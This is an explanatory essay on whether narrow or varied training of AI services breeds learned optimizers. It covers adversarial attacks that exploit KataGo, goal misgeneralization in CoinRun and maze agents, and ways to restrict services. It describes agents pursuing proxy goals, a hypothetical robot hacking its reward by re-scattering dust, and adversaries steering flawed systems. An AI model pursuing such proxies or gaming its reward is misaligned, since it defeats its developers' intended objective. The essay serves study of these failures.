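| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
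| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary almost never won once KataGo used 4,096 visits. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it attacked, and the adversary from the last round still won often at much higher visit counts.

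Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practices only against itself sees only the positions its own style of play produces, and strong players may rarely build these rings. If so, KataGo's training was unintentionally narrow, because its enormous number of positions all came from one kind of opponent.

### Results since 2024

Combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two and lowered the estimated probability of a successful attack to 23.91%, from 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. They measured this on 24 recorded games by the original cyclic adversary, so the result shows better resistance to a known attack. The defenses of Tseng and colleagues also did well against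 known attacks before new adversaries beat them.

KataGo's developers kept working on the problem. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of downloadable versions, says training to fix blind spots and particular misjudgments continued through 2025. In 2026, the developers released KataGo's own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results against cyclic attacks, and stronger play alone is poor evidence that those attacks have stopped working.

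Outside Go, training against attackers has sometimes protected systems from attacks they weren't trained on. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained this way became more robust on separate tests, although the trained attackers tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks.

### Patches and general remedies

The rule against early passing completely fixed one kind of failure, because it covered every position in which passing could change the result, including positions the adversary had never reached. It also had little effect on KataGo's strength. When both programs used search, the patched one won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. Programmers could write the rule because they could state exactly what was going wrong.

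KataGo also has help with *ladders*, long zig-zag sequences in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. Networks like KataGo's have trouble following these sequences to the end, so KataGo's programmers give the network an extra input that marks stones anywhere on the board that an opponent could capture in a ladder. The network doesn't have to learn to follow the sequences itself.

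Training against cyclic attacks worked more like a collection of patches than a general defense. The defended networks often failed when the attack changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, though people find these differences subtle and they hardly change how to defend. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared training against a specific exploit to squeezing a balloon, because the weakness moves somewhere else.

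Replaying old attacks therefore doesn't show whether a defense is general. KataGo would have passed that test easily after nine rounds. The better test is to train a new adversary against the finished system, with enough computation to have a realistic chance of succeeding.

Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks on KataGo take too much computation to be practical. Most of the computation in this training goes into finding the attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

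### Does defense make search more likely?

Training against attacks adds instances, which can make search the better option in the budget model. In the earlier example, this happens above 30 instances. Suppose a fraud classifier handles 10 kinds of payment, and its developers add 40 attacks that each need a different response. Heuristics alone now supply 60 bits per instance, down from 300, while a mixture with 50 bits of search supplies 80. Search is now the better option, even though the service still does the same job.

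Opponents also adjust to each defense. Training on new attacks in every round adds to the incentive to adapt at run time that Hubinger and colleagues expected from varied environments. Tseng and colleagues mention the alternative of continuing to update a program while opponents try to exploit it. That would let the base optimizer do more of the adapting, though it would still respond only after an attack had begun.

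The Go experiments probably created only a little of this pressure. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, so one good method for judging large rings could have defended against nearly all of them. These attacks would count as roughly one extra instance in the budget model. A fixed procedure might be enough to judge the rings, without any search. The experiments mainly measured win rates, so they don't show whether the defended networks began to search internally.

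To make Go programs more robust, Tseng and colleagues recommend training them against many more attacks and developing more efficient ways to produce varied ones. Other methods train against a population of different opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one method, *MAESTRO*, that varies the opponent and the environment together. These are sensible responses to the failures in Go, but they add the kind of diversity that the 2019 argument associates with learned optimizers. A developer who keeps training narrow so that a system doesn't learn to search may leave more weaknesses for opponents to find.

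However, search at run time doesn't necessarily fix those weaknesses. An internal search that relied on the same mistaken evaluations as KataGo's external search would presumably fail in the same positions.

### Broken heuristics and misdirected competence

An unfamiliar situation can make a heuristic fail, or it can reveal that a learned optimizer has the wrong objective, as with the maze network that stops at the green arrow.

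The Go failures look like broken heuristics rather than skillful pursuit of some other objective, because the mistakes don't seem to serve any objective. In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no reason, and then a rule against repeating earlier board positions stops it from capturing a stone in return. Tseng and colleagues note that the exchange wouldn't have helped KataGo even without that rule. The cyclic attack seems to exploit a mistake about who is winning rather than a preference for losing, since KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is badly wrong and more search makes its judgment of the decisive positions more accurate.

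The early passing is slightly more ambiguous. KataGo passed as though it would get points for territory that still contained some of the adversary's stones, but such territory didn't count under the rules in use. One could describe this as playing for the wrong score. However, the network was playing without search, and it may simply have misjudged when the game was safely over, which would also explain the behavior.

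The Go results therefore aren't evidence that narrow training produces dangerous learned optimizers, but they do weaken the claim that heuristics are safer than search. A broken heuristic has no objective of its own, which makes it less likely to cause systematic harm, but an opponent can exploit it to pursue theirs. The cyclic adversary caused the same kind of mistake in game after game, and a fraudster who found a similar weakness in a classifier could use it to steal money repeatedly.

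An opponent could exploit a misdirected optimizer differently, by using its goal to steer it. Someone who knew that a robot was searching for green arrows could put one wherever they wanted the robot to go. The robot would use its own navigation skills to get there, even through a maze the opponent didn't know how to solve.

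## Should builders restrict or widen the training of a service?

Restricting a service's training may keep the network from learning to search, but it also leaves more objectives that fit the training data. If a learned optimizer arises anyway, its objective is then more likely to be wrong, because when many objectives earn the same training score, most of the learned optimizers that score well will have an unintended one. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *unidentifiability*.

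Suppose that in the maze with red doors, every door is also in the north wall. A system then earns full reward whether its goal is "reach a door", "reach something red" or "reach the north wall". Adding blue doors and red chairs rules out "reach something red", and putting doors in other walls rules out "reach the north wall". But each change makes training more varied, which by the budget argument can favor search.

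Varied training could be more or less risky than restricted training, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose restricted training has a 5% chance of producing a learned optimizer, and that optimizer has a 60% chance of having a harmful objective. The combined risk is 3%. If varied training produces a learned optimizer 30% of the time, but only 5% of those optimizers have a harmful objective, the risk is 1.5%. If 20% of them do, the risk is 6%. Nobody has measured these chances for a real service.

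More varied training might not even make the system's objective more accurate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network can do less work at run time if training gives it a *proxy*, a convenient stand-in for the base objective. For example, people avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, which takes much less thought than working out how an injury might affect their chances of having children in twenty years. A complex environment contains more possible proxies, and using them saves more work. Training can correct the objective only if it includes situations where following the proxy gives a bad result.

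### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with coins in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

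The training layouts varied enough that the agents learned to handle new ones, but the coin's position never changed. Langosco and colleagues argue that both conditions are necessary for this kind of failure, which they call *goal misgeneralization*. With too few layouts, an agent tends to memorize sequences of moves and then play new levels badly.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with a different kind of variation. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of a training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

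In a less encouraging maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. The agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese in other positions, but it kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

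### How much variation is enough?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested the remedy more systematically by training a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to open chests with keys, and the likely mistake was to collect far more keys than it needed.

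The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal called for different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%. When they sampled levels at random, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a safe general rule.

Training rewards average performance, so rare levels where the proxy and the intended goal diverge have little effect. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and the two goals require different behavior in a share $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha$ is 0.1%, its average score is within 0.001 of the best possible, so training that stops slightly short of the best score may never correct it.

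Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed training more often on levels where the agent has high *regret*, meaning that its score is far below the best possible for that level. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so this method selects more levels with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret can't lose much by pursuing a proxy in any level available to the method.

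Current methods only approximate this ideal. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The most advanced one, which also edited levels and used the exact best score for each, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of such levels tested. But when it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than random sampling in the key maze.

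The method also assumes that developers can generate levels that separate the goals and can reward the right behavior in them. They don't have to know the proxy in advance, but if the level generator can put the coin only at the end, choosing among its levels won't help.

These results suggest that the trade-off may be milder than it first appears. Placing coins randomly in 2% of levels changes only 2,000 of the 100,000 the agent already had to handle, so it could correct the objective without adding many instances. It might still encourage search, because running right is no longer enough and the agent has to find a route to the coin. To test this, researchers would need to compare the internal workings of agents trained with and without the randomly placed coins.

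### The wrong goal without search

An agent that ignores a coin and runs to the end of the level could be searching for a way to get there, or it could be following a few rules, such as "move right" and "jump over obstacles". Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimizers, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without them.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a baseline program that learns nothing and just cycles through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The baseline got randomly placed coins in 55.50% of levels, because coins often lay in its path. The trained agent got them in 59.13%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to skill at avoiding obstacles, since the agent would jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. Langosco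 and colleagues used a different baseline, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.

A service can competently pursue the wrong goal using heuristics alone, without search, which weakens the case for restricting its training. A developer who restricts training to avoid learned optimizers still has to check what the service does when its usual cues are misleading.

### Ways to restrict a service

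Besides limiting the training data, developers can restrict a service's inputs, its memory, its computation or its job.

A *fixed input format* removes irrelevant variation. For example, a fraud classifier could accept a form with set fields instead of free text. But a network that has seen only one format may depend on it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that language models trained to play Sokoban with written-out reasoning still did poorly when the researchers renamed the actions. Adding varied prompts to the training largely fixed this. A fixed format also doesn't limit what the fields describe, so the service may still have to classify millions of different payments.

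Developers can also make a service *refuse unfamiliar inputs or send them to a person*. Drexler expected that asking people for advice would often be economical. If a service receives a million requests a day and escalates 0.5% of them, and each takes a person two minutes, the reviews take about 167 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The service also has to recognize which inputs to escalate. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle contains only familiar objects, so a detector that looks for strange images could miss it.

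Armstrong and colleagues found a method that needs one human answer instead of one for every unusual level. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared the training levels with images from 50 new levels, without any reward information from the new ones. It produced two candidate objectives, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two images. After more training on the chosen objective, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method only works if the right objective is among the candidates, and the result comes from a single game.

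*Clearing the memory between calls* keeps a service from carrying a computation or plan from one request to the next, which limits how much it can search. But customers then have to explain their problems again, and long projects become difficult. Developers would also have to block indirect memory, such as notes the service writes to a file and later reads. Even then, the service could still search within one call. The Sokoban networks planned using memory that they needed only during a single level.

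*Limiting run-time computation* leaves less room for search, as penalties on running time do. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that if search arises anyway, a network with little computation may rely more on proxies, because it can't work out what serves the base objective. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. This works well until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

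The downside of this limit may also be hard to notice in ordinary tests. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a language model to act in several simulated environments. Letting it reason step by step during training didn't always improve its performance on the training task, but was crucial for preserving its performance on other tasks. A developer who tested the model only on familiar inputs could conclude that the extra computation was unnecessary.

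### Splitting a broad job

Drexler's 2019 report recommends building broad abilities by combining focused ones. A travel service, for instance, could have separate parts for finding flights, comparing hotels and checking a calendar. Each part would need to learn fewer kinds of cases, and developers could test it separately.

A service split into narrow parts still needs a coordinator to combine them. If a customer wants to attend a wedding, avoid overnight flights and spend less than $900, the coordinator has to decide which parts to call and how to resolve conflicts. It therefore faces much of the variety that the developers removed from the other parts. If they train one network to coordinate thousands of trips, they may shift the pressure toward search onto that network instead of reducing it.

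Programmers could write the coordinator themselves, perhaps with an external search they can inspect. This works best when they can specify in advance how the parts fit together. If they train all the parts jointly on the customer's satisfaction, the combination is effectively one system with a varied task, even if each part has its own name.

Splitting a job among services also adds opportunities for mistakes. If a job needs ten services in a row and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds only about 90% of the time. A coordinator that can detect and repair errors would do better, but it would have still more unusual situations to handle.

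### Narrow use after broad training

Drexler reconsidered his services model in 2023. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the services model still fit, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts. In his view, this makes the models cheaper, better and more reliable at those jobs.

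He was less optimistic about general agents. He still saw no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable than services, but in light of language models he thought they might be easier to build than he had expected, and would probably be developed. A language model that can imitate many kinds of people could also easily imitate a dangerous agent. He was somewhat reassured that these models acquire broad knowledge mostly from text, with little or no training through action. He thought further training on particular tasks was less dangerous than extensive reinforcement learning on general ones.

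That reassurance is weaker now, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results, has become a standard stage in developing advanced language models. A company may use such a model only to process refunds, but the model may still have been trained on programming, mathematics and many other tasks.

Liu and colleagues' results partly support Drexler's 2019 claim that strong optimization for one job removes unrelated abilities. They took a small general language model with a little training on a shopping task, then used reinforcement learning to train it on a simple one-box version of Sokoban. Its success rate rose from 12.5% to 48.5% at Sokoban but fell from 34.4% to 15.0% at shopping, so narrow training weakened an unrelated ability without eliminating it. When the researchers first gave the model broader training that included shopping examples, the later Sokoban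 training reduced its shopping success only from 38.3% to 34.0%.

Objectives from earlier training may persist too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to reach objects in mazes. In 96 cases, they trained a network to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained it for equally long on a second kind. They tested the networks in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Features of the first goal continued to attract the networks, even when those features had no role in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, such as color, the second stage strengthened the network's attraction to that feature and slowed the development of its attraction to the new goal's other feature.

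This is a reason not to infer a service's objective from its final stage of training. But the networks in these experiments learned to pursue a particular goal in both stages, whereas language models first learn to predict text. The results may therefore apply better to a service trained by reinforcement learning on several tasks than to one based only on text prediction.

### Can a restricted service compete?

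Specializing a general model through further training clearly helps, as in Liu and colleagues' Sokoban results, but those results don't show that a model trained from scratch on one task can compete. In 2023, Drexler cited evidence that much smaller models trained for particular tasks could outperform large language models. The small models were narrow in use and took little compute to run, but they had learned partly from a large model's outputs, so broad training still contributed to their skill.

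Go and chess programs show that training from scratch can work extremely well. They can generate millions of practice games, and the rules determine who won. Few commercial services have that much accurate training data. A company that trained a customer support system from scratch would have to teach it language using only the company's own records.

Varied training can also improve performance on new problems. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared two versions of a language model, one trained on varied worked examples and the other on examples that were similar to each other. Both then had the same reinforcement learning. On types of problem absent from the worked examples, the version trained on varied examples solved 16.9 percentage points more within eight attempts. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other version missed,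 and missed 53 that the other solved. The advantage remained even though the reinforcement learning had included the types of problem missing from the worked examples.

A developer who restricts training may therefore lose to a competitor who trains broadly and then specializes. Restricting what the finished service is allowed to do is probably easier to sustain commercially. A refund service can have a spending limit and no access to other systems without losing any of the language skill it needs.

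### The best case for each policy

Restricted training makes most sense when the developer can list nearly all the cases, the cases rarely change, and simple responses are good enough. For example, a company might need to send each standard form it receives to one of twelve departments. It could train a small network from scratch, test it on every type of form, and send anything else to a person. Search would do little to improve the network's performance, and ambiguity about its objective would matter less because the possible objectives would rarely conflict. This depends on the network's inputs staying within the types of form it was tested on, even when someone is trying to deceive the service.

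Widening training makes the most sense for a service that has to act in unfamiliar situations, such as a delivery robot. The robot needs general navigation skills, whether or not they involve search, so restricting its training would make it less useful and leave it unclear which destination it had learned to seek. The developer should vary features that usually coincide with the intended goal, such as the color and position of doors, and reward the robot for reaching the goal when they don't coincide. Varying only the floor plans could make the robot better at navigating to the wrong place.

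The case for widening is also strong when developers start with a foundation model. The model may already have learned to search during its earlier training, and developers can't rely on narrow final training to remove that ability. If every example in the final stage allows the same shortcut, the result is a capable system with an ambiguous objective, much like the CoinRun agent. Varying those examples would address this without broadening the service. For example, the delivery robot could train with doors of every color and still not be allowed to leave the building.
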